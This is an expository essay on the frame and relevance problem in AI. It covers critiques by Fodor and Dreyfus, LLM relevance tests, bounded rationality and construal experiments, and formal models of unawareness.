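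Their alternative weighs the benefit of processing a piece of information against the effort, much as cost-benefit accounts of what to represent do. They illustrate it with a lottery whose prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. The message "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "You have won $10, $500, or $1000", because more follows from it. The first message is also more relevant than a logically equivalent one that requires the ticket holder to work out a square root, because it takes less effort to understand.

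A reasoner cannot compare every possible line of thought in this way, since the comparison would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson propose that it start with whatever is easiest to notice and whatever comes most readily to mind. This method depends on a link between ease and relevance, which evolution and learning have provided. They have shaped people to notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and a person who sees a snake finds it easier to recall facts about snakes. Several lines of thought compete for attention at any time, and the mind can drop one when it stops producing results. Sperber and Wilson accept that such a mind would abandon some promising ideas too early.

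In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Steven Pinker objects to Fodor's comparison of common sense with science. The scientific community has connected distant pieces of evidence over centuries, and Fodor treats this collective achievement as evidence of what one person's common sense can do. If ordinary thinking is much more limited, the gap between people and computational models may not exist. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Peter Carruthers sketches a design for this more limited kind of mind. Sentences of natural language combine the outputs of specialised mental modules, and a generator of new sentences supplies suppositions. He expects that a computer could carry out the steps in a manageable time.

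Fodor answered appeals to human limitations by arguing that even a reasoner who need not consider all the evidence has to stop somewhere, and that pointing out that people also stop does not explain how to choose where. Evolution and learning partly answer this objection. Natural selection can leave a species with good habits of attention that nobody justified beforehand, because animals with worse habits left fewer descendants. This seems enough to refute the argument that no computational process could think as people do, since people also work within limits they cannot justify.

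Habits of attention work well in environments like those that produced them but may miss what matters in others, so the limits they set are not safe. Fodor's claim that any restriction might exclude something important therefore still applies as a warning to designers, even though his conclusion about minds doesn't follow.

### The regress of contexts

A designer might hope to write rules for which facts are relevant in which context. If a robot takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea, the fact that it can now fill the cup is relevant. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. So the designer writes one list of relevant facts for making tea and another for cleaning.

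Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an early critic of artificial intelligence, argued that this only moves the problem, because the robot now has to recognise which context it is in. A teapot on the counter is a sign of tea-making, unless someone has put it there while cleaning the cupboard. To decide which signs to go by, the robot must recognise a broader context, such as whether it is tea time or the day for spring cleaning. That context has its own relevant signs, which the robot can identify only by recognising a still broader context, and so on. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Dreyfus concludes that the researcher "is faced with a regress of contexts".

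The regress would end if the robot had a widest context that it did not have to recognise. A chess program has one, because it is always playing chess, and so did the early systems that researchers tested in simplified worlds. According to the encyclopedia, researchers in the classical tradition could expect the regress to end in ordinary life too. Their critics answer that the successes came from narrow domains, whereas people cope with contexts that keep changing.

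Dreyfus's argument also assumes that a system must select the relevant features before it can recognise a context. A neural network need not do this. One that has learned to classify photographs of kitchens computes its classification from all the pixels at once, without first applying a rule about where to look. This avoids the regress only for information the network has already received. Someone chose where to point the camera, and a robot that moves its own camera must still decide which information is relevant to gather.

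### Fridgeons and the counting of changes

The law of inertia assumes that an action leaves most things as they were. Fodor questioned what "most things" means. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" exactly when his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so one small action changes an astronomical number of things.

In a model with 20 ordinary features, switching off the refrigerator changes one of them. If the designer adds 1,000 features, each recording whether a particular particle is a fridgeon, the same action changes 1,001 of the 1,020 features. Recording the distances between blocks instead of their positions also makes a single action change more features, but the increase is far smaller.

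The philosopher Nelson Goodman had posed a similar puzzle about induction. He defined "grue" as applying to green things before some future time *t* and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, but if we expect emeralds to remain grue, we predict that they will be blue after *t*. An emerald that stays green stops being grue at *t*, so whether it has changed depends on which word we use to describe it.

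A designer can state in one logical formula what switching the refrigerator does to all fridgeons. The difficulty is to justify leaving fridgeons out of the list of features. Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from knowing that a particle is a fridgeon, so the inference is not worth making. Refrigerated food, by contrast, keeps longer and tastes different, and other conclusions follow from these facts. Sperber and Wilson expect people to favour concepts that belong to a causal theory. They admit that a concept can have many implications and still be useless, and give astrology as an example.

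The definition of a consequential feature also excludes fridgeons. Two states of a kitchen that differ in whether a particle is a fridgeon must also differ in whether Fodor's refrigerator is on, so a model that records whether it is on loses nothing by omitting fridgeons. But applying this test requires knowing what affects the outcome, which was the original question. Fodor's example also shows that the number of features a model omits depends on the vocabulary used to describe them, so the count means little unless the vocabulary is stated.

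### Whether this is one problem

Some researchers in artificial intelligence objected to giving all these puzzles the same name. In *The Robot's Dilemma*, a 1987 collection, Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, wrote that Fodor did not know it "from a bunch of bananas". *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) distinguishes Dennett's question of how to ignore what is obviously irrelevant, Fodor's question of how to avoid odd concepts such as the fridgeon, and John Haugeland's question of how to keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. Lormand agrees that these questions have only a superficial connection with the original problem, but says that anyone who wants to explain human thought as computation must still answer them.

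In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) proposes restating the frame problem in its general form, as how to design a machine that uses information well enough to do what intelligent agents can do. She argues that researchers have narrowed the problem by assuming that the machine must contain symbols whose formal relations match the relations between their meanings. A computer responds to a symbol's form, such as its letters, while a person responds to its meaning.

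Miracchi's example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you should bring a gift. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in any number of wordings. The gift may be wine, flowers, or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words are not an invitation if the colleague is asking you how to phrase one to somebody else, and a bottle you buy on the way but mean to keep is not a gift. Miracchi concludes that no rule linking particular sights and sounds to particular movements would capture the social rule.

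She therefore wants researchers to ask how a machine's computing, body and surroundings could together produce an agent that is sensitive to relevance. She compares this with the way an animal keeps its temperature steady. Several mechanisms contribute and compensate for one another, and none of them alone amounts to temperature control. She recommends starting with simple robots and adding abilities step by step.

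Miracchi's evidence that formal systems are brittle comes from robotics and from neural networks of the late 2010s. Language models now recognise dinner invitations in a wide range of wordings, which counts against her expectation that formal processing could imitate such skills only under tightly controlled conditions. She could still reply that a language model imitates sensitivity to meaning without having it. But for a designer who wants to know whether the agent will bring a gift, how often the imitation fails matters more than whether the model has that sensitivity.

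### Relevance learned from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have sidestepped the frame problem. He starts with animals. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating its chances of being poisoned, because evolution has given it a sense of taste that replaces the calculation. Its eyes also pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background. In his account, values work as "relevance filters" that determine what deserves attention, and an agent that tried to build a neutral description of the world before evaluating it would never finish.

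Language models learn their filters from text. Heylighen calculates that if an answer has 500 words and each can be any of 10,000, there are 10^2,000 possible answers, too many for any computer to compare. A language model instead estimates how plausible each possible next word is, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats. With Heylighen's figures, that takes 10,000 estimates at each of 500 steps, or five million in all. Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next one. The model learned these weights from human writing, in which people mostly mention what is relevant to their subject.

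Language models offer a strong reply to the story of R2D1. A model asked how to get a battery off a wagon that also carries a bomb does not have to derive and reject a theorem about wall colour. Its designers did not have to write rules of relevance either, so they avoided the regress that Dreyfus described.

A language model learns in this way what people have found worth mentioning in the circumstances they wrote about. People who sleep in beds are unlikely to have written about the danger of a robot vacuum cleaner catching a sleeper's hair. In the terminal experiments by Singh and colleagues, agents that had learned where they could normally save files kept relying on that assumption after the researchers had made it false. Heylighen describes the models as focusing on what experience has shown to be relevant in similar contexts. But deciding whether a new context is similar in the ways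 that matter is also a judgement of relevance, and the model's training may not have prepared it for that.

### A test with ten facts

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the relevance problem into a test. Oka prompts a language model to act as a city guide and gives it ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car on the street, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays, mimosa in bloom, and flashing windows in a distant building. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model must identify which facts affect the choice of route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt also includes two changes that require the model to revise its plan: construction has closed the path near the café, and the visitor wants to take a train to a museum after the library.

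Oka gave this prompt to 13 models, five times each, without worked examples. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers out of 10 on each of six criteria, including selection of relevant information, adaptability and clarity, for a maximum score of 60.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
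| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 28–28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi 3, compressed version | 19.0 | 19–19 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0–0 |

The four commercial models did much better than the nine small open ones, the largest of which has about 3.8 billion parameters. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem. The low scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge relevance, because several of the small models often gave no answer or only fragments. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

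The grading is a more serious weakness. ChatGPT 4o was the only grader and also one of the models under test. It was not given the models' names, but it may still have scored answers like its own more highly. Oka did not compare its grades with those of human judges, and acknowledges that this still needs to be done. The grades for Phi 3 are also odd, because Oka describes the answers of the full and compressed versions as the same in surface content, yet one received 28 points and the other 19.

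The correct answer is also unclear. The prompt provides no map, so nobody can tell whether the unstable building is near the route to the library. The grader's one criticism of ChatGPT 4o was that it sometimes treated the flashing windows as relevant and sometimes did not. Either could be right, because the windows might be reflecting the sun or someone might be signalling for help. A high score shows that an answer sounds sensible, which is some evidence of good judgement but does not establish that the route would work.

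Above all, whoever wrote the prompt had already chosen which facts to mention. Oka's models only had to make ten yes-or-no judgements, one for each item on a list, and the prompt also included the news that the path was closed. A guide in a real city has no such list, and has to notice that a building is unsafe among thousands of other things in view, or think to ask whether the path is open. R1D1 would also have had little trouble with its bomb if it had been given a list of ten implications that included the explosion.

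The terminal experiments come closer to the original problem, because the researchers changed the environment without telling the agents. The agents did better when the instructions stated the change. Some of the gain must have come from information they would not otherwise have had, but they had often already seen evidence of the change and failed to interpret it. They were better at using a relevant fact once it was pointed out than at recognising one themselves. Language models have therefore made real progress on the relevance problem without eliminating it, mainly where a person has already narrowed down the facts.

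### Noticing in the moment and listing in advance

Even if later models closed that gap and picked out what mattered as reliably as a careful person, their designers would still not have a list of what matters. Dennett discusses an older attempt to provide one, in which Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving a program a stock of stereotyped situations. Minsky called these frames and Schank called them scripts. Each one directs the program to certain features and fills in the rest with normal assumptions. Dennett describes this as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems that the program is likely to meet. It worked while events followed the script or an expected variation on it. When they did not, the program usually could not recover, and a designer had to add a provision for that case.

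A script records its designer's judgement of relevance, so other people can read it and look for omissions before anyone uses the program. A learned filter may cope with far more situations, but it consists of millions or billions of numbers, and these determine what is relevant only when the filter is applied to a particular situation. The designer can ask a language model to list everything that might matter in a kitchen, and may well get a useful list. But that list depends on guesses about which kitchens and tasks will come up, which aren't needed when the model is responding to a particular kitchen and task. Heylighen thinks language models have got round the frame problem, but he also thinks that no agent could list everything that might become an obstacle to its plans. The two claims are compatible because the first is about choosing a next step in a given context and the second is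 about covering all contexts in advance.

Dennett suggests that a robot that makes midnight snacks should at least be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. A robot that could be surprised in this way might try to lift the glass, fail, and take another from the cupboard. It would have dealt with a feature that nobody had listed in advance. Its designer could add glue to the list afterward, but that would not help the designer predict what the robot will have to notice in another kitchen.

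## Small models for bounded agents

An agent that thinks for too long may act too late, and every feature in its model gives it more to think about. It can therefore be sensible to leave features out, even some that matter. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and artificial intelligence, made such limits central to the study of decisions. He used the term bounded rationality for the idea that what is reasonable to do depends on the time, information and computing power available.

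Simon was responding to the standard theory, in which a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An action with a 30 per cent chance of gaining 10 points, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 3. This sum is easy, but the agent has to compare every available action, using a model of what each might lead to. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this problem is intractable in general, because all but trivially small cases can take an astronomical amount of computing. Simon proposed that people satisfice, which means they settle for an option that is good enough. A robot that satisfices takes the first clean cup that will hold the tea, without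 comparing it with the others in the cupboard.

### Look before you leap

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known axioms for expected-utility theory in 1954, but he thought the theory applied only in what he called a small world. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. "Look before you leap" suits a small world, where an agent can consider every possibility before acting, while "Cross that bridge when you come to it" suits a large world, where the agent cannot consider some possibilities until they arise. Savage also wrote of a "grand world", described in full detail. Each state of a small world stands for a set of grand-world states, just as one state in a robot's model can stand for a group of kitchen states.

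In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside small worlds. Many economists now treat the theory as the rational way to make any decision. Savage's axioms require an agent's probabilities to be consistent with one another, though not necessarily accurate, and making them consistent takes work. Binmore describes an agent called Alice who starts with gut feelings. She asks what probabilities she would assign after each possible course of events. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, giving more weight to those she trusts most. Savage similarly revised his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais when he learned that they were inconsistent.

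Once Alice has finished, she can derive all her answers from a single set of starting probabilities, called a prior. She does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In Binmore's reading, the rule only saves her from remembering every answer, because she did the thinking beforehand.

The amount of thinking soon becomes unmanageable. In a kitchen with 20 two-valued features, Alice might learn either value of each feature or nothing about it, so there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) possible bodies of evidence. Binmore adds that in science nobody can even guess which possibilities future researchers will take seriously. If Alice has not thought through the implications of something that happens, she may have good reason to change her mind in a way that Bayes' rule does not allow.

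People who apply the theory more widely reply that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Theorems show that an agent's probabilities approach the true ones as data grows. Binmore points out that these theorems assume a finite set of states, each with some probability in the prior, and he doubts that a large world has a "true" distribution to approach. Another reply is that an agent who knows nothing should treat all states as equally likely. Binmore asks how Alice could be so certain which states there are when she knows nothing about how likely they are.

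Binmore accepts a more modest defence, that the theory can be a useful tool without being the only rational way to decide. He does not object to statisticians who choose a prior because similar ones have worked well on similar problems. Nor does he object to using the theory in games, which are small worlds almost by definition. A designer can therefore use expected utility inside a small model, but still needs a way to choose the model.

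### What a representation is worth

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, apply the idea of utility to that choice. They call a simplified representation of a task a construal. The agent plans as if the construal were accurate and then carries out the plan in the real environment. The value of a construal *c* is:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, and U(π_c) measures how well that plan works in the actual task. The cost |c| is the number of cause-and-effect relationships that the construal includes. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone moving a coffee table, whose construal includes the effect of pulling the table but not of bumping into the couch. As a result, the person makes a plan that seems fine but has them back into the couch.

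Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and it loses one point for each second it takes and one for each obstacle it represents. A sofa blocks the direct route. If the robot leaves the sofa out of its model, it runs into the sofa and takes 20 seconds. If it includes the sofa, it plans a route around it and takes 12.5 seconds, including half a second lost brushing against a footstool. It can avoid that delay by representing the footstool too. A lamp stands in a far corner, away from both routes. Since the robot can include or leave out each of the three obstacles, it has eight possible models.

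| Obstacles represented | Seconds taken | Cost of representing them | Value of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Sofa | 12.5 | 1 | −13.5 |
| Footstool | 20 | 1 | −21 |
| Lamp | 20 | 1 | −21 |
| Sofa and footstool | 12 | 2 | −14 |
| Sofa and lamp | 12.5 | 2 | −14.5 |
| Footstool and lamp | 20 | 2 | −22 |
| All three | 12 | 3 | −15 |

The best model contains only the sofa. Representing either object takes one point, but representing the sofa saves 7.5 seconds and representing the footstool saves half a second.

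In Ho and colleagues' model, people are more likely to choose better construals but do not always choose the best one. The probability of choosing a construal c is proportional to exp(VOR(c)/α), with α set to 0.1. A person facing the robot's task would be about 148 times as likely to represent the sofa alone as to represent both the sofa and the footstool. The probability that a person represents a given obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

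### The maze experiments

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had a start, a goal, a cross of black walls in the centre and several blue obstacles, whose positions varied from maze to maze. For a maze with seven obstacles, the researchers' program found the best plan for each of the 2^7 = 128 possible construals and evaluated that plan in the full maze.

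In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would represent. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. These ratings might have reflected what people noticed while moving rather than while planning, so in another version, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared at the first move and half of the trials ended after two steps. The model still predicted people's awareness ratings.

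Another experiment, with 156 people, used obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best path. Half of the participants had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. In two more experiments, 167 and 179 people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. They were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model ranked higher, and they looked at those obstacles for longer.

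Ho and colleagues also tested people who did not have to plan. Some looked at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot, and others followed a trail along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for these groups' answers. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal. Removing the model from the combined analysis always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. In the initial experiment, removing an obstacle's distance from the path the person took caused a larger loss.

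The experiments give good evidence that people leave out obstacles that make little difference to their plans. They are weaker evidence that people find the best possible construal, because a simpler process could produce similar results. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people start by imagining a route and add an obstacle only when the imagined route runs into it. They reanalysed the maze data with a model of this process. For the two experiments in which people uncovered obstacles with a mouse, its predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho and colleagues' model. In the memory experiment, the two models' correlations were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

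Chen and colleagues then designed a test in which the two models made opposite predictions. Participants saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball would hit some obstacles without changing which bucket it landed in. It would hit others only about half the time, but hitting them made a large difference to the result. The model from Ho and colleagues predicts that people will remember the obstacles that affect the result, whereas the just-in-time model predicts better memory for those the ball is more likely to hit. People's memories correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with the other model's. People therefore seem to represent what they encounter in imagination, even if it turns out not to matter.

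### Building a model for the question at hand

Everyday questions can draw on almost anything a person knows, whereas a person in a maze can see all the obstacles or knows where to look for them. Wong, Collins and colleagues propose in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) that people answer such everyday questions by building a small model for each one. They call a system that does this a Model Synthesis Architecture, and they built one by combining a language model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) with a language for writing probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program picks some values at random, such as an athlete's strength, and computes what follows from them.

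Given a story about a tug-of-war tournament, the language model first translates the reported results and the questions into code. It then writes down background knowledge that seems relevant, such as how strength and effort affect an athlete's pull, and lists which variables depend on which. It writes a program from these notes. It produces several candidates at the earlier stages, scores them and keeps the best, but the system accepts the first program that runs. The system runs this program many times with different random choices, discards the runs that contradict the reported results, and takes its answers from the rest. In Savage's terms, the language model picks out a small world, and the program simulates possibilities inside it.

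Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. The stories described tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and each came with eight questions about the athletes and future matches. Participants gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were.

- In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how factors such as strength and effort determined the results.
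- In the second, 80 people read descriptions that named these factors but left out how they worked, so participants had to fill this in from their own knowledge.
- In the third, 20 people with no knowledge of the system made up comments that would change their predictions, such as that one athlete had just had an energy drink. Another 20 people judged nine tug-of-war and canoe stories with these comments added.

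The third experiment is the closest to an open environment, because the researchers did not choose the new variables. The programs they had written by hand for the first two experiments, one for each sport, had no variable for energy drinks, but the architecture wrote new programs that did. In one, an energy drink multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. In another, an athlete who had pulled a shoulder muscle in an earlier match had 70 per cent of their usual strength.

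In all three experiments, the system's answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. Wong and colleagues also gave the stories to the same language model without the programs, asking it either to answer directly or to reason in words first. The full system was closer to people's judgements overall. Its advantage was largest in the third experiment, while the two approaches did about equally well on the biathlon stories. The researchers noticed that the language model alone sometimes overreacted to surprises. If a fast runner lost once to a slower one, the model might switch to rating the slower runner as faster, despite the other results.

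These results show agreement with people rather than accuracy, and the participants' answers varied enough to make the comparisons imprecise. The language model dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect that leading reasoning models would do better on their own and also write better programs, so the advantage may not stay this large. The system also had trouble inventing new concepts. It could handle a comment that an athlete was fast until an injury in match four only after the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events.

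The system also did not have to discover the new variables, because a person had already decided what to mention, as in Oka's test. The system worked out how an energy drink would affect an athlete's performance, but the fact that someone had drunk one was already in the text.

### The cost of valuing omissions

The formula from Ho and colleagues is hard to apply because exactly calculating U(π_c), the result of using a plan in the actual task, requires a model of the whole task. Their program had one because the researchers had built the mazes. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent would then do more work to find the best small model than to plan with the full model. For a kitchen with 20 features, it would have to use the full model to compare 2^20 = 1,048,576 small ones. It could use a medium-sized model for the comparison instead, but then it would need some way to assess what that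 model left out, and so on.

Rich and colleagues describe a similar regress in theories that rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. An agent with many heuristics has to choose one for each situation, and choosing may be harder than applying it. Supporters of these theories suggest a further heuristic for choosing, which is open to Fodor's objection that nobody can justify in advance where a heuristic ends the search. Ho and colleagues use their calculation as a standard for judging people's construals. They leave open how people find those construals and do not claim to have solved the regress.

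An agent can stop the regress by estimating the value of a feature from experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of planning a route through one's hometown, where useful landmarks come to mind because of earlier trips. The language model in Wong and colleagues' system similarly learned from text what tends to matter, so it does not need a larger model of each tournament. But learned estimates may be wrong for unfamiliar tasks. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* raises this problem with the example of an animal that looks for food by generalising from where it has found food before.

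Evolution might also have supplied good heuristics, so that individuals don't have to work out which to use. But Rich and colleagues prove that the task evolution would face, such as finding a set of heuristics that work well enough in the relevant situations, is intractable too. They find that evolution could tractably produce an agent designed to maximise expected utility, though that agent would then face intractable decisions.

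Their proofs concern methods that must work for every case of a problem, so evolution may still have found habits that work well enough in particular environments. The proofs do show that one cannot assume evolved heuristics are close to the best possible. A household robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer would have to find its heuristics some other way.

An agent can also start with a small model and revise it. In the just-in-time model, the agent adds obstacles during a single simulation, so it never compares construals. Chen and colleagues tested this in 40 randomly generated mazes and found that the just-in-time model represented fewer obstacles on average than the method from Ho and colleagues, without making worse plans. But the agent could check the whole scene at any time, and an obstacle mattered only if it was close to the path. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that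 most real scenes are more complicated. For example, a robot that cannot see round a corner may be unable to revise its model until after a collision.

Binmore similarly recommends that Alice think again after an event whose implications she had not explored, and he suggests how she could keep using her old probabilities. Suppose an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others, and Alice has considered only whether the next ball will be red. She then learns that the other balls are black or white in an unknown proportion, and that she will win a prize if the next ball is white. Her old probabilities imply only that the chance of a white ball is between 0 and 2/3. Binmore proposes that she judge the bet by some average of these two limits. The method helps Alice adjust once she knows that the colour white matters, but she could not have used it to discover this beforehand.

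These replies show that an agent can find a useful small model without first building a complete one. But without a larger model, the agent cannot prove that its small model is the best available, or calculate exactly how much worse the omissions will make its decisions.

### What follows for a designer

Even if a designer could calculate the value of every small model exactly, the best one for the robot crossing the room would still omit the footstool and the lamp. The footstool delays the robot by half a second, and the lamp would matter if the robot drove into the corner. Both are consequential features, so even the best small model has a model gap, although the designer's list may include both objects.

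Which objects are worth representing depends on the robot's task and what is at stake. Suppose the robot is now carrying hot tea, and brushing against the footstool spills the tea and loses 10 points. The value of the model that contains only the sofa falls from −13.5 to −23.5, while the model with both the sofa and the footstool stays at −14, so the larger model is now better even though the room hasn't changed. If the robot's task is to change the bulb in the lamp, it will have to represent the lamp as well.

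More computing power can reduce the gap. If it lowers the penalty for representing each obstacle from one point to 0.1, the best model for the original task includes the footstool but still omits the lamp. As long as representing a feature carries some penalty, the best model will leave out any feature whose benefit is smaller than that penalty.

A designer who knows that the robot will carry tea can repeat the calculation before putting the robot to work. But the calculation compares only models built from the obstacles the designer has listed. If the room also has a glass door that the designer never considered, all eight models omit it, and the designer could not detect the omission from their calculated values.

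## Possibilities the modeller has not thought of

The designer who overlooked the glass door never listed it as a possible obstacle. A designer who had thought of the door but judged it unlikely would have listed it with a small probability. Economists and logicians call this condition unawareness. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

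### Three conditions that resemble unawareness

A modeller can give something a low probability only after thinking of it. The people assessing the threat at the Thule radar station gave a Soviet attack a low probability, which they could have raised if more evidence had come in. The station's designers had not thought of the moon returning a signal, so they had no probability for it to raise.

Under ambiguity, people know what could happen but not how probable it is. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics*, repeat an example with two coins. Extensive tests have shown that one coin is fair, and nobody knows anything about the other. A gambler might give heads a probability of 50 per cent for the tested coin, but only a range such as 45 to 55 per cent for the untested one. The gambler still knows that either coin can land heads or tails.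 Unawareness means that the gambler has not thought of a possible outcome, such as a coin rolling down a drain.

People can also know that they are ignorant. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) discusses a doctor working fifty years earlier who did not foresee AIDS. She was unaware of it, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, the question would have ended her unawareness and she would have known that she didn't know.

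The word "unaware" covers different failures. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. They also mention being unable to process a claim, such as a very long sentence made of familiar words. The robot's designer knows what a glass door is, so a colleague or a checklist could have supplied the missing entry, but nobody could have told the doctor about a disease that had not yet been discovered.

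### Knowledge in a state-space model

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, Ω. An event is a set of states, so "somebody broke in" is the set of states in which somebody broke in. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows an event if the event is true in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E.

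Dekel and colleagues use a scene adapted from Sherlock Holmes to show how such a model might seem to capture unawareness. A household has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at dogs. There are three states: a human intruder came (a), a strange dog came (b), or nobody came (c). If the dog barks, Watson knows that the state is a, and if the cat howls, he knows that it is b. If he hears nothing, he fails to infer that nobody came and still considers all three states possible.

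In state a, Watson knows that there was a human intruder. In state b he does not know this, and he knows that he does not, because he can tell from the howling that the intruder was a dog. In state c he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it, which looks like unawareness of the human intruder.

But in the same model, Watson never knows that the state is c, and in every state he knows that he does not know this. He is therefore aware of the event that the state is c. "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is true only in state c, so in the model it is the same event as the state being c. He would therefore be aware of being unaware of a human intruder. This makes no sense, because although he might suspect that he has missed something, he could hardly know what it is and still be unaware of it.

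### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues asked whether any model of this kind could do better. They write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and they propose three conditions on it:

- **Plausibility:** An agent that is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- **KU introspection:** An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. In symbols, KU(E) = ∅, where ∅ is the set with no states in it.
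- **AU introspection:** An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

Standard models also assume necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows the whole state space. In every state, it knows that the true state is one of those in Ω. Under these four assumptions, the agent is unaware of nothing. The proof takes four steps:

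1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) = ∅. Its complement ¬K(U(E)) is therefore Ω, so ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

U(E) is therefore contained in the empty set, whatever E is.

Dekel and colleagues give the example of a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. Since he is unaware of this possibility, he is also unaware of his unawareness, and so he does not know that he does not know of it. But nobody ever knows of such unawareness, so the statement "he does not know of his unawareness" is true in every state. Anyone who knows the whole state space knows whatever is true in every state, so the man must know that this statement is true, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that he does not.

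Necessitation is an obvious assumption to question. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent violates it, so it cannot be used against the standard model. Rathke proposes a revised version of the assumption that allows for unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had also tried a weaker assumption, under which an agent that is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as that the claim implies itself. Under this assumption, an agent that is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing, so the model is of little use for describing someone who has overlooked a driveway regulation.

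The theorem concerns models and does not show that people are aware of everything. Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard model's use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. An unaware agent's descriptions should contain less than the analyst's.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced a generalised model in which several people can be unaware of different things. Schipper illustrates a later version with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce this by $20, and the buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The analyst uses four sets of states, which describe both features (four states), only the lawsuit (two), only the innovation (two), or neither (one). The owner reasons with the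 lawsuit states and the buyer with the innovation states. Each also knows that the other is unaware of something, and represents the other's view by the single state that describes neither feature.

### A defence of ordinary models

Fritz and Lederman reply that one set of states is enough. The proof assumes that the conditions hold in every state of the model, but some states only represent what the agent considers possible. For example, an analyst studying rational people who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which those people are irrational, without predicting that they ever will be. Fritz and Lederman therefore require the conditions to hold only in the states that represent situations the analyst wants to describe.

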